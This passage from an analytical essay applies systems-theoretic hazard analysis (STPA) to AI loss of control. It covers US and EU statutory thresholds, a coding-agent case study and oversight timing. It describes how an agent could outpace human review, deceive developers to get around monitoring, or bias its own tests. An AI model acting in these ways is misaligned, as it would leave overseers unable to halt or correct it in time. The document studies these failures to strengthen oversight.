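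It also matters whose control is at stake, and over what. Chin and colleagues stress that one group can control a situation that another has lost control of, and that people can lose control at a low level while keeping it at a higher one. An engineer who can't predict an agent's next command may still be able to shut the agent down. They also cite Nyholm's 2022 argument that self-control is usually good, but control over other people can be slavery, and some forms of control over AI might be wrong too.

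Carlucci and colleagues use "loss of control" for both a hazard and a loss. They define loss of control inside an AI company as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. That state is a hazard, but one of their losses is "Loss of human agency or control over internal infrastructure or codebase". If nearly the same condition appears as both hazard and loss, the hazard leads to the loss almost by definition, and the worst-case conditions that should connect the two add nothing to the analysis. A clearer version would define the hazard as "nobody can halt the agent's changes in time" and the loss as something people can no longer achieve as a result, such as keeping a hospital's records accurate.

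Official definitions also vary. The EU's Code of Practice refers to risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", so losing that ability is the source of the risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". That condition brings the scenario closer to a loss, because a hazard that nobody can ever correct is hard to distinguish from the loss it would lead to.

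### Losses that take decades

The *International AI Safety Report* also distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which an AI undermines people's control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually stop exercising meaningful oversight. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described an extreme form of passive loss, which they called gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, the economy, culture and governments come to depend less on people and respond less to what they want, until people can't meaningfully influence what happens to them.

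The definition of a loss doesn't require it to be sudden. Leveson and Thomas include environmental pollution among their examples, and pollution can take decades to build up. But it is hard to say how much gradual change is too much. If people could overturn 2% fewer of the important decisions made by machines each year than the year before, then after 30 years they could overturn only about 55% of what they could at the start. A government that reviewed the change annually and set its alarm at 5% would never trigger it. The loss has to refer to a fixed starting point, as in "citizens can overturn fewer than 80% of the decisions they could overturn in 2026". At 2% a year, the country would reach that level in the twelfth year.

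A slow loss can be stated as an outcome if someone is willing to choose what to measure and what level is unacceptable. Finding the hazards is harder, because a hazard must be something the system's designers can control, and no company controls a whole economy. A government could define the system more broadly and find more of the hazards. A developer could list the loss and admit that its analysis covers only a small part of the causes, which is more honest than leaving the loss out.

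### How California and New York chose their numbers

Lawmakers in California and New York have written unacceptable losses into statute. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law in an archive of AI legislation, contains a definition of "catastrophic risk". It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

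- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The first half of the definition is a loss in the STPA sense, with a number attached. The number could easily have been different. California Assembly analyses give the threshold as more than 100 people in an earlier version of the bill and more than 50 in the later one, and the findings at the start of the act don't explain either figure. Lawmakers probably didn't mean the human and financial thresholds to be equally bad, but any such pair implies a dollar value per casualty, here about $10 million in the earlier version and $20 million in the later one.

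The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally defined "critical harm" differently, as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless lawmakers replaced its text with California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, compromised on a version that took much of its wording from California. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

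The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has California's lower casualty figure and its requirement that the harm come from a single incident, which the original definition of critical harm lacked. The lower figure makes the Act look stricter, but the single-incident requirement limits what it covers.

| Text | Casualties | Money | Single incident required | What the model must do |
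|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or listed crime without meaningful oversight, or evade control |
| RAISE Act, original | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No | Contribute to harm through a weapon, or act without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
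| RAISE Act, final | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Same as SB 53 |

New York's final text also excludes falls in share value from damage to property. An accident that wiped $5 billion off a developer's market value and did $200 million of damage to other people's property would fall short of the financial threshold. Investors may well regard the $5 billion loss as unacceptable, but lawmakers decided that this law wasn't meant to protect them.

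### What falls between the threshold and the list

Because SB 53 requires both an outcome and a pathway, a very bad outcome can fall outside its definition. Suppose 200 hospitals use the prescribing model, and the confusion between pounds and kilograms kills 60 children over a year. That exceeds the law's threshold of 50 deaths, but the model didn't help with a weapon or escape anyone's control, and a doctor signed every order. A court might also regard the deaths as 60 incidents rather than one. The original RAISE Act wouldn't have required a single incident, but it would still have required a weapon or a crime without meaningful human intervention.

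Some cyberattacks can also be left out, because the second pathway covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a power grid, supervises each step, and 100 people die, the attack doesn't seem to fit any of the three pathways. A weapon made under the same close supervision would fit the first. It's hard to justify this difference by what happens to the victims.

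The thresholds also leave gaps. An attack that seriously injures 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold, because the law doesn't add injuries and property damage together. A manipulated election might do no physical damage. Gradual disempowerment, however bad it becomes, is very hard to fit into the definition because of the single-incident rule.

A list of pathways is still useful. If the law named only the outcome, AI developers might have to account for any large accident in which someone had used a model, including accidents that medical or aviation regulators already investigate. A developer can also prepare for three pathways more easily than for every route to 50 casualties. But with a list, lawmakers have done part of the hazard analysis, and a developer who follows the statute has no duty to look for pathways the lawmakers missed. SB 53 also requires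 large developers to describe how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so although the law starts from deaths and damage, it leads back to testing for dangerous capabilities.

SB 53 has a broader category, the "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state within 15 days of discovering it (72 hours under New York's final law). The category includes loss of control that causes a single death or injury, a much lower bar than 50. It also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. In STPA terms, developers have to report hazards as well as losses, and this is probably where the law comes closest to loss-first analysis.

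### Europe's version

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk partly by its effects, which can include harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no casualty figure, and the losses it covers go well beyond injury and property damage. A manipulated election would clearly be relevant, and harms that build up slowly could be too.

But the same definition requires the risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The unchecked dose in the hospital would probably not meet that condition, because the doctor and pharmacist could have relied on each other in the same way with much simpler software. The voluntary Code of Practice names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers who follow it must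 also look for others.

This approach is better than SB 53's at catching harms that nobody listed, because it requires the developer to look for them. It's worse at settling arguments, because a company that doesn't want to find a "significant" effect on society can easily say it hasn't found one, but it can't dispute that 51 deaths exceed SB 53's threshold of 50.

### Red lines

Some scientists and campaigners want governments to agree on things that AI systems must never do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed five such red lines in Beijing in March 2024: AI systems shouldn't copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval, unduly seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their designers and regulators about any of this.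 In September 2025, more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026.

Most of the Beijing red lines prohibit things that could lead to losses, rather than the losses themselves. The scientists would forbid a model from copying itself without permission because of what could follow, even though the copying hasn't yet harmed anyone. Regulators can enforce such a rule before anyone dies. But it carries the same risk as California's pathways, because whoever draws the line has to know in advance how the harm will happen. No one would have thought to prohibit a form with no unit for weight.

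Sixteen companies came closer to naming intolerable outcomes when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The companies were to choose the thresholds themselves, with input from governments where appropriate, and could define them by capabilities, estimates of risk or the setting in which people use the model. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is one answer to which losses are unacceptable, and the people who would bear that harm had little say in it.

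For a few months, New York's original RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Someone would still have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, but the prohibition was tied directly to an outcome, regardless of the developer's own capability thresholds. The final version replaces that prohibition with a requirement that large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk and follow what they have published.

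## Tracing a loss back through the control structure

Once a team has chosen its losses, it has to find the decisions that could lead to them. STPA does this in four steps:

1. Define the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, a map of who or what constrains what, and what information comes back.
3. Take each command on the map and work out when it would lead to a hazard.
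4. Explain why a controller might do that, or why a correct command might not work.

In March 2025, the engineering standards body SAE International published J3307, a standard for the method. Carlucci and colleagues cite it as a sign that industry is adopting STPA.

In the hospital with the ambiguous scale, the first step identified one loss and one hazard. The loss (L-1) is death or serious injury from treatment. The hazard (H-1) is an approved order that exceeds the safe dose for the patient's weight. Analysts number losses and hazards so they can refer back to them in later results.

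### Drawing the control structure

A control structure contains controllers, the processes they control, commands and feedback. Leveson and Thomas call commands "control actions" and put whoever has the most authority at the top of the diagram, so commands run down and feedback runs up. In the hospital, management sets procedures for the doctors, doctors approve orders, the pharmacy releases drugs, and nurses give them to patients. A doctor is both a controller and a controlled process, because she directs treatment and follows the hospital's procedures.

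Each controller has a process model (its beliefs about the thing it controls) and a control algorithm (how it chooses a command). The pharmacist's process model included the belief that the doctor had already checked the dose. His control algorithm was to release any order that a doctor had signed and the software had passed. That would have been reasonable if his belief had been true, but the doctor had not checked the dose.

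Analysts use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. In Leveson and Thomas's example, an aircraft's automatic brake controller has to pulse the brakes when the wheels skid, so it needs feedback about skidding, which wheel-speed sensors can provide. The pharmacist is responsible for rejecting overdoses, so he needs to know the child's weight in kilograms, but the record gives only the number 44. An analyst who followed this procedure might notice the missing unit before reaching the third step.

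An arrow on the map shows that one party can send a command or information to another, who may not receive, believe or obey it. Not every influence counts as control. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic controllers respond, but the controllers still have authority over the airspace. Similarly, an AI agent may persuade an engineer to approve its code by explaining it, but the explanation is feedback, and the engineer is still the controller.

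Analysts can start with a very coarse diagram. Leveson and Thomas say that one controller, one command and one process are enough, and that a team can split the boxes later. A single box for "pharmacy" keeps the diagram readable but hides any misunderstanding between the pharmacist and the pharmacy's software.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context, assuming worst-case surroundings. Leveson and Thomas give four ways this can happen:

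1. The controller doesn't give the command.
2. The controller gives the command.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

The doctor's command "approve order", for example, is unsafe when the dose exceeds the safe limit. It is also unsafe when the doctor gives it before the nurse has weighed the patient. The fourth way doesn't apply because approval has no duration, but it would apply to a drip that a nurse leaves running after the patient has received the full dose.

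Not approving an order is also dangerous if the patient urgently needs the drug. But this doesn't lead to H-1, because nobody has approved an overdose. Leveson and Thomas treat a mismatch like this as a sign that the team may have missed a hazard. The team should go back to the first step and add H-2, "a patient doesn't receive necessary treatment in time".

A well-formed unsafe control action has five parts. In "the doctor approves an order when the dose exceeds the safe limit for the patient's weight [H-1]", they are:

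| Part | In this example |
|---|---|
| Source | The doctor |
| Type | Gives the command |
| Command | Approve order |
| Context | The dose exceeds the safe limit for the patient's weight |
| Link to hazards | H-1 |

People most often go wrong in describing the context, the conditions that make an action unsafe. "The doctor approves an order, resulting in a death" gives the outcome but not when approval is unsafe, so nobody can turn it into a rule. "The doctor approves an order when she wrongly believes the pharmacy will check it" includes one possible cause, and the team may then stop looking for others. The context should be the true state of the world, whatever the doctor believes.

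Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists. In the hospital case, removing the doctor's mistake from the list because the pharmacy checks doses would repeat the reasoning that led to the child's death.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", but this claim covers only types of command. A team can fill in all four and still miss the context that matters, because nothing in the categories would prompt anyone to consider, for example, that a ward's scale might read in pounds.

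The team then turns each unsafe control action into a constraint on the controller, such as "the doctor must not approve an order when the dose exceeds the safe limit". For a late command, the constraint is a deadline. Leveson and Thomas write the deadline as "within TBD seconds", and the engineers fill in the number once they know enough about the system.

### Explaining the command

A loss scenario is the chain of causes behind an unsafe control action, or behind a correct command that doesn't take effect. The 2018 handbook divides scenarios into those two types. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) splits each type in two, which gives four classes. The table illustrates them with the hospital and the AI company that Carlucci and colleagues analysed.

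| Class | What goes wrong | In the hospital | In the AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller has correct feedback but gives an unsafe command | The record is right, but the doctor signs an overdose because she expects the pharmacy to check | Staff see that they should stop an agent, but the approval procedure takes too long |
| 2 | The controller acts on wrong, late or missing feedback | The record gives the child's weight as 44, with no unit | The alert is waiting in a queue |
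| 3 | The command is correct, but something prevents it from being carried out properly | The doctor cancels an order, but the pharmacy never receives the cancellation | The stop command goes to the wrong copy of the agent |
| 4 | The command arrives, but the process doesn't respond as expected | The dose is normal, but the child's kidneys clear the drug unusually slowly | The agent stops, but automated systems have already picked up its harmful code |

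The child's death involved Class 2, because the weight on the record was misleading. Adding a unit to the form would fix that, but the Class 1 problem would remain, and an overdose with another cause might also get through.

A scenario has to describe how causes combine, because a list such as "sensor failure" and "loss of power" would amount to a failure mode and effects analysis. In one of Leveson and Thomas's scenarios, an aircraft has just landed and its anti-skid system is pulsing the brakes. The measured wheel speed briefly drops to zero, so the brake controller registers the aircraft as stopped and doesn't brake, although nothing has broken.

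Thomas introduced the classes because practitioners liked the structure of the third step and found the fourth too ad hoc. His procedure also relies less on searching backward than the older one did. The analyst writes one broad scenario for each class, looks for a solution, and adds detail only after failing to find one. To refine a Class 1 scenario, the analyst asks why the controller would make that decision, and must consider reasons that don't involve any failure. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, reports that on one real project the subject experts answered that question in under 15 minutes.

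Thomas illustrates the procedure with the Mars Polar Lander, which cut its engines 40 metres above the surface. In the broad Class 1 scenario, the touchdown input correctly indicates that the lander is in the air, but the controller shuts down the engines anyway. The obvious fix is a rule that the software must not cut the engines without an active landing signal. According to Thomas, the real software lacked this rule, and the earlier safety assessment missed this because it looked for failures. The false signal from the legs lasted only a moment, so the rule could have saved the lander.

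Thomas lists projects in nuclear power, space, aviation, cars and software that used the new procedure over eight years, and says that all of them found scenarios people had overlooked. This is encouraging, but he is reporting on his own method, and a second careful look at a complex system often finds something new with any procedure. He also admits that the new procedure takes longer to teach, and that he doesn't know whether it takes longer to carry out.

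### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues presented their analysis of a generic AI company and its coding agent at a 2026 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Mylius had already applied STPA to frontier AI, focusing on the loss of proprietary information. Carlucci and colleagues focused more on L-6, the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code.

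The analysis draws only on public documents, including developers' safety policies and risk reports, laws, and research on keeping AI agents under control. It examines whether people could still lose control even if the company already protects its model weights, monitors its agents, has people review code before it goes into shared software, restricts what at least some agents can run, and investigates incidents.

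Their analysis has eight hazards. Two matter most for this example:

- H-4: The safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy.
- H-6: The agent works faster than the company's oversight can detect a problem and intervene.

The other six cover an agent with more permissions than it needs, code that nobody has independently checked, monitoring data that reaches people only through automated filters, tasks the company has not validated the agent for, safety tests the agent has influenced, and dependencies that make it unsafe to shut the agent down.

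The control structure has three controllers. A safety and security team oversees the agent, an engineer gives it work, and the agent changes the company's code. They have seven commands between them:

| Controller | Commands |
|---|---|
| Safety and security team | Stop an instance (a running copy of the agent); replace its output with a trusted model's |
| Engineer | Stop an instance; give instructions in chat; change permissions |
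| Agent | Write code; run commands on the computer |

Both the team and the engineer can stop an instance, so each may assume the other will. Carlucci and colleagues include this among their scenarios, and the doctor and the pharmacist had the same problem.

They found 22 unsafe control actions among the seven commands. In UCA-4.3a, the team stops the instance too late, after the agent has produced dangerous or harmful output. This unsafe control action has all the parts it needs to be well formed: the team is the source, "too late" is the type, "stop an instance" is the command, and the harmful output already produced is the context.

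The links to hazards are less consistent. In the body of the paper, Carlucci and colleagues link UCA-4.3a to H-4, and in their full table they add the hazards about excess permissions and unchecked code. They never link it to H-6. That looks like a mistake, because one would expect a team to stop the agent too late if the agent works faster than its oversight.

Two of their scenarios explain why the team would be late. In procedural delay, a Class 1 scenario, the team knows it should stop the agent but the company's decision process takes too long. In delayed feedback, a Class 2 scenario, a warning exists somewhere in the system but reaches the team late or never. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe reviewing agents' sessions after they finish. A reviewer might therefore merge an agent's code before the monitoring system produces a risk score for it.

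These scenarios need different remedies. If the procedure is slow, the company could let the person on duty stop an agent without asking anyone. That wouldn't help if the person on duty hasn't received the warning.

### How fast the oversight has to be

For each hazard, Carlucci and colleagues write one constraint to prevent it, a second to respond if it occurs anyway, and a third to recover once it has caused losses. For H-6, the first constraint requires the time taken to detect a problem and intervene to be "shorter than the AI system's operational velocity". A time can't be shorter than a speed, so the constraint needs rewriting before anyone can check it. A version that compares two times is:

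time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversible harm

All of these times should start at the agent's first harmful action. Delayed feedback lengthens the time to detect, and procedural delay lengthens the time to decide.

Carlucci and colleagues, citing a March 2026 post by OpenAI, put the delay between the end of an interaction and its review at about 30 minutes. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the team needs 15 minutes to decide and one minute to stop the agent, so the whole response takes 46 minutes. Suppose too that the harm becomes irreversible after 60 actions. If the agent takes one action a minute, the team has 60 minutes and stops it with 14 minutes to spare.

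The company then upgrades to a model that takes an action every ten seconds. The agent now completes the same 60 actions in 10 minutes, and it has taken 276 actions by the time the team stops it. The unchanged safeguards worked for the old model but are now far too slow. The upgrade has created both H-4 and H-6.

| Situation | Detect | Decide | Act | Total | Time to irreversible harm | In time? |
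|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 min | 15 min | 1 min | 46 min | 60 min | Yes |
| New model | 30 min | 15 min | 1 min | 46 min | 10 min | No |
| New model, instant decision | 30 min | 0 min | 1 min | 31 min | 10 min | No |
| New model, instant detection | 0 min | 15 min | 1 min | 16 min | 10 min | No |
| New model, both faster | 2 min | 5 min | 1 min | 8 min | 10 min | Yes |
| New model, its code held for an hour before use | 30 min | 15 min | 1 min | 46 min | At least 60 min | Yes |

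With these numbers, even removing one delay completely isn't enough, so the company has to shorten both or give itself more time. The second constraint for H-6 suggests gaining time by slowing the agent down or holding back its output until oversight catches up. Slowing the new model to its predecessor's pace would give up the speed the company upgraded for. Holding the agent's code for an hour lets it keep working at full speed, but only prevents harm that depends on someone using the code. Deleting records or sending confidential data outside the company does immediate damage, so someone needs to approve actions like these in advance.

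The 30-minute figure may also understate the time to detect, because it is measured from the end of the interaction. Carlucci and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff often use its model Mythos Preview for tasks lasting hours or a whole day. If an agent does something harmful five minutes into an eight-hour session, and the review comes 30 minutes after the session ends, 8 hours and 25 minutes pass between the action and the review. If the monitoring never flags the action, the delay may have no limit.

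STPA analyzes the worst case, so the inequality has to hold even when the right person is asleep and the queue of alerts is long, not just on average. OpenAI reported that its monitoring passed on about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts for investigation over five months, or roughly seven a day. That seems manageable if the alerts arrive evenly, but most of a week's alerts could arrive in one afternoon.

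A company could meet the deadline by stopping agents at the slightest suspicion, but the same analysis lists the opposite mistake, stopping an agent that is working normally. Stopping an agent halfway through a change can leave a system corrupted. False alarms can also make engineers less willing to obey the next stop command. A sensible company would therefore try to make stopping and restarting an agent less disruptive, so that a mistaken stop does little harm.

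### What the published policies leave out

The time to decide depends partly on who has the authority to decide. The STPA analysis didn't show who has that authority, because its control structure represented the company's whole oversight operation as one box. Carlucci and colleagues examined the question with a related method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which checks whether a description of a planned system is complete and coherent. AI companies don't publish such a description, so the team wrote one for a generic company, based on existing laws and published safety policies and reports.

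They mapped 21 control relationships and found about 50 points where the description was incomplete or inconsistent. The public documents contain a lot about monitoring and access controls, but less about who sets the policies behind them. For example, they describe software that blocks commands outside an approved list, but not who updates the list. They also don't name anyone responsible for assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, although California law requires the assessment.

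Carlucci and colleagues also found that an executive safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but that no one is named to restrict its use. The documents mention a capacity to pause or restrict a model if the company loses confidence in it, without specifying who would decide to do so.

Carlucci and colleagues' table also lists safety officer decisions that can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, so the gap is only the lack of a named person who can pull back a model already in use. They acknowledge that companies may well have such a person and not say so publicly. If a company has no such person, staff would have to work out who can decide while the agent is still running.

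The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), pointed to possible problems in ordinary work. Safeguards can erode gradually as exceptions pile up and people relax alert thresholds. In code review, the agent submits an explanation along with its code, and a reviewer who reads the explanation may check whether the code does what the agent claims instead of whether it's safe. An agent's own code and tests can also become the standard against which people judge its later work, so an agent with a consistent blind spot could build it into the tests that are supposed to catch it.

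Carlucci and colleagues recommend that regulators consider requiring companies to report operational figures regularly, including the time from an alert to an intervention. Companies would publish only summaries and give an auditor the full data in confidence, since details of the monitoring could help an attacker. The auditor could use those figures to estimate the left-hand side of the inequality for a real company. Estimating the right-hand side would still require judgement about when a particular harm becomes irreversible.

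### How much weight the results can bear

Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they can't say whether any of their scenarios has happened or how often it might. The public documents were more useful than they had expected and gave them enough to build a plausible control structure, but a company's description of its code review doesn't show whether reviewers read the code carefully. The lack of operational data affects FRAM most, because FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls.

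They deliberately didn't rank their results. They had no data on how often things go wrong or how bad the consequences are, so they thought a ranking would look more precise than it was. This is honest, but it leaves a company with a long list and little idea of where to start. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses each could lead to, but that wouldn't help much here, because seven of the eight hazards can lead to L-6 and all eight can lead to loss of reputation.

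A language model also generated about 250 scenarios for the 22 unsafe control actions, or roughly three for each action in each of Thomas's four classes. These were too detailed to be useful for such a simple control structure, so a second instance of the model grouped them into general types. There are about 30 types according to the text, but 35 in the table. Carlucci and colleagues checked the output, but noticing a missing scenario is harder than checking a listed one. They warn that the model may have influenced which scenarios they considered, and that the list may be incomplete.

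The simple control structure limits the results too. In the STECA model, a warning passes from an automated monitor to a filter, then to human auditors, and then to the people who respond to incidents. The STPA model groups all of these into one safety and security team. The STPA analysis can therefore show that a warning might arrive late, but not whether the filter or the auditors held it up. A company that wanted to shorten the delay would have to model each part of the team separately and repeat the last two steps for each one.

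Another team would probably have drawn a different map, but STPA at least leaves a record that lets other people check this one and find omissions. For example, the timing and duration columns are empty for the command to replace an agent's output with a trusted model's. But the team could easily replace the output too late, after someone has used it, or go back to the agent's own output too soon.

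## The argument that a list of capabilities leaves hazards out

The case against relying on a list of dangerous capabilities has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A general-purpose model's abilities are open-ended, so no finite list of specific abilities covers them.
2. Harm depends on combinations of abilities, on a model's tools and access, and on its setting, so harm can occur without any single ability crossing a threshold.
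3. Some losses need no dangerous capability.
4. Therefore, passing every test on the list doesn't show that the losses won't happen.

"Passing" means scoring below the threshold. Either premise 2 or premise 3 would be enough to support the conclusion, but premise 1 alone would not, because every ability missing from the list might be harmless.

### Open-ended abilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) describes its list of dangerous capabilities as "non-exhaustive". The list deliberately leaves out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet and understanding text, although both could help an attacker. This was sensible because a test for reading comprehension would flag every modern model.

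Premise 1 is true, but partly for a trivial reason. Anyone can lengthen a list of specific abilities by splitting its entries, for example by counting persuasion in Dutch and in Danish separately. A gap matters only if the missing ability could contribute to a loss, and testers often can't know that in advance. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason step by step made it significantly better, so anyone who tested it at release would have underestimated it.

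A list can also contain broad entries, such as long-horizon planning or the ability to do AI research. A model that could replace an AI company's research staff could presumably learn many other skills, so a test for research ability might warn of dangers that nobody had listed. This answers premise 1 as worded, because the premise is about specific abilities.

Testers still need specific tasks to measure a broad capability such as "AI research". A score on 200 programming and research tasks, for example, would apply to the rest of AI research only if a model's skills rise and fall together, and they don't always. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that language models gave novices usable instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents for a cloning task. A single score for laboratory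 biology would have averaged the two results. Broader entries leave out fewer hazards, but their scores reveal less about any one harm.

### Combinations and settings

Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities. A list of n capabilities has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of one or more. For 10 capabilities that is 1,023, so a team that tests each capability separately seems to miss the 1,013 combinations of two or more.

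Most of those combinations don't matter, because many have no plausible connection to a loss and others repeat a smaller combination. For example, 256 (2⁸) of the 1,023 combinations include both deception and hacking. If those two capabilities are enough for some attack, the 255 combinations that add other capabilities to them are redundant for that attack.

Testers don't need to go through all 1,023 combinations, because a model has all its abilities at once. If they give it a task that requires planning, deception and hacking, they test all three together. Someone still has to think of the task, but the problem is smaller than the number of combinations suggests.

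The setting in which a model is used is harder to account for in a list of capabilities. Suppose a harmful job has three steps, and a developer adds safeguards once a model succeeds at any step more than half the time. A model that succeeds 45% of the time at each step would not trigger the safeguards. Its chance of completing all three steps in one try is about 9% (0.45³). If the tries are independent and nobody intervenes, its chance of succeeding at least once is 25% in three tries and 85% in twenty. The number of tries depends on usage limits and monitoring, which are not capabilities of the model.

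A model that can't do one of the steps at all may still be dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues point out that the user can sometimes supply the missing skill, or get it from hired workers or another AI system.

Testers can reply that they already test the worst case by giving the model every tool and plenty of tries. This is a good reply for deliberate attacks, because more access rarely makes an attack harder, but not for accidents, where less access can be more dangerous. In the hospital with the ambiguous scale, a model that could also see the child's weight at earlier visits might have flagged 44 kilograms as a mistake, so a test that gave the model the full medical history could have missed the problem. Premise 2 still holds, though more because of settings than because of combinations.

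### A precedent from chemical safety

American regulators have used a list of chemicals to try to protect people from industrial accidents. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed an estimated 2,000 people in 1984, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began work on a rule for chemical processes that could cause a catastrophe. Since 1992 the rule has applied to processes that contain a listed chemical at or above a set quantity, and to large amounts of flammable liquid or gas. The original list had 131 distinct chemicals. OSHA included 38 of them because the National Fire Protection Association had rated them 3 or 4 on a 0-to-4 scale of instability.

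A company that the rule covers must analyse the hazards of the whole process. OpenAI's framework also uses a list to determine when further analysis is required, since staff write a safeguards report only for a model that has crossed a threshold.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) reviews 167 serious accidents from January 1980 to June 2001 in which a chemical reaction got out of control, killing 108 people in total. More than half involved chemicals outside the process safety rules of OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency. OSHA's rule covered the chemicals in 30% of the accidents and didn't cover them in 50%. Coverage was unknown for the other 20%.

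The Board attributed 36% of the accidents to incompatible chemicals coming into contact. In 1999, a truck driver brought a load of sodium hydrosulfide to the Whitehall Leather Company in Michigan during the night shift. The shift supervisor had only ever received one chemical on that shift, which the staff called "pickle acid", so he assumed this was the same and sent the driver to the pickle acid tank. The two chemicals reacted and produced a poisonous gas that killed the driver. Neither chemical was on OSHA's list. In STPA terms, the supervisor's process model was wrong about what was in the truck, and a longer list would not have corrected it.

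The Board concluded that "using lists of chemicals is an inadequate approach" to regulating reactive hazards, and that regulators and companies must also consider combinations of chemicals and the conditions of each process. It examined a proposal to extend OSHA's list to every chemical with an instability rating of 1 or more. By the Board's figures, the longer list would have covered the chemicals in about 42% of the accidents. Another 21% involved chemicals rated 0, and 36% involved chemicals with no published rating.

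These figures don't measure how well the rule worked. The Board calls its data only a sample, and the data include accidents from before 1992, when the rule didn't exist. An effective rule can also raise the share of accidents that involve unlisted chemicals, because it prevents accidents with listed ones. Suppose 100 accidents would happen without a rule, half of them with listed chemicals, and the rule prevents 80% of the accidents in that half. Ten accidents with listed chemicals remain alongside 50 with unlisted ones, so the unlisted share rises from 50% to 83%.

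The evidence about causes is better. More than 90% of the accidents involved hazards the published literature already described. The Board had information on causes for only 37 accidents, and just one of those involved a previously unknown hazard. Chemists mostly knew that these reactions were dangerous, but the rule rated chemicals one at a time. AI developers have much less literature to draw on, but they can give a model tools and watch what it does, which is a better test than rating a chemical by itself.

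OSHA was slow to revise its list, which would have been the obvious remedy. It issued the list in 1992 with instability ratings from a 1975 publication, and hadn't updated it by 2002. Labour unions had petitioned for a broader rule after an explosion killed five workers at a New Jersey plant in 1995, but trade associations had opposed it, mainly because of the cost. CHEManager (2014), a trade publication, reported that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board was still asking EPA to extend its rules to reactive chemicals. The Board was still asking manufacturers how they managed these hazards in a later draft survey (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2023).

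AI companies revise their lists much faster than OSHA did, so this objection to premises 1 and 2 is stronger for them. But they can also shorten a list, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion. Lawmakers will probably be slower to change the three pathways in California's statute. People usually add an entry after someone has thought of a new way for an accident to happen, or after an accident has happened, which is too late if the accident is irreversible.

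### A listed capability without the harm

Because harm depends on the setting, a list of capabilities can also overstate the danger. A model can have a listed capability, or at least score as if it did, without the loss occurring.

Frontier language models outperform experts on some tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. To test whether they help novices in a real laboratory, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They gave 77 people frontier models and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. The participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers.

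Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference is small enough to be due to chance. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with models and 12% without, so they overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much the models would help.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Some of the work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching, such as keeping cells free of contamination. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A test of expert-written questions does not measure these difficulties, even if the model answers every question correctly.

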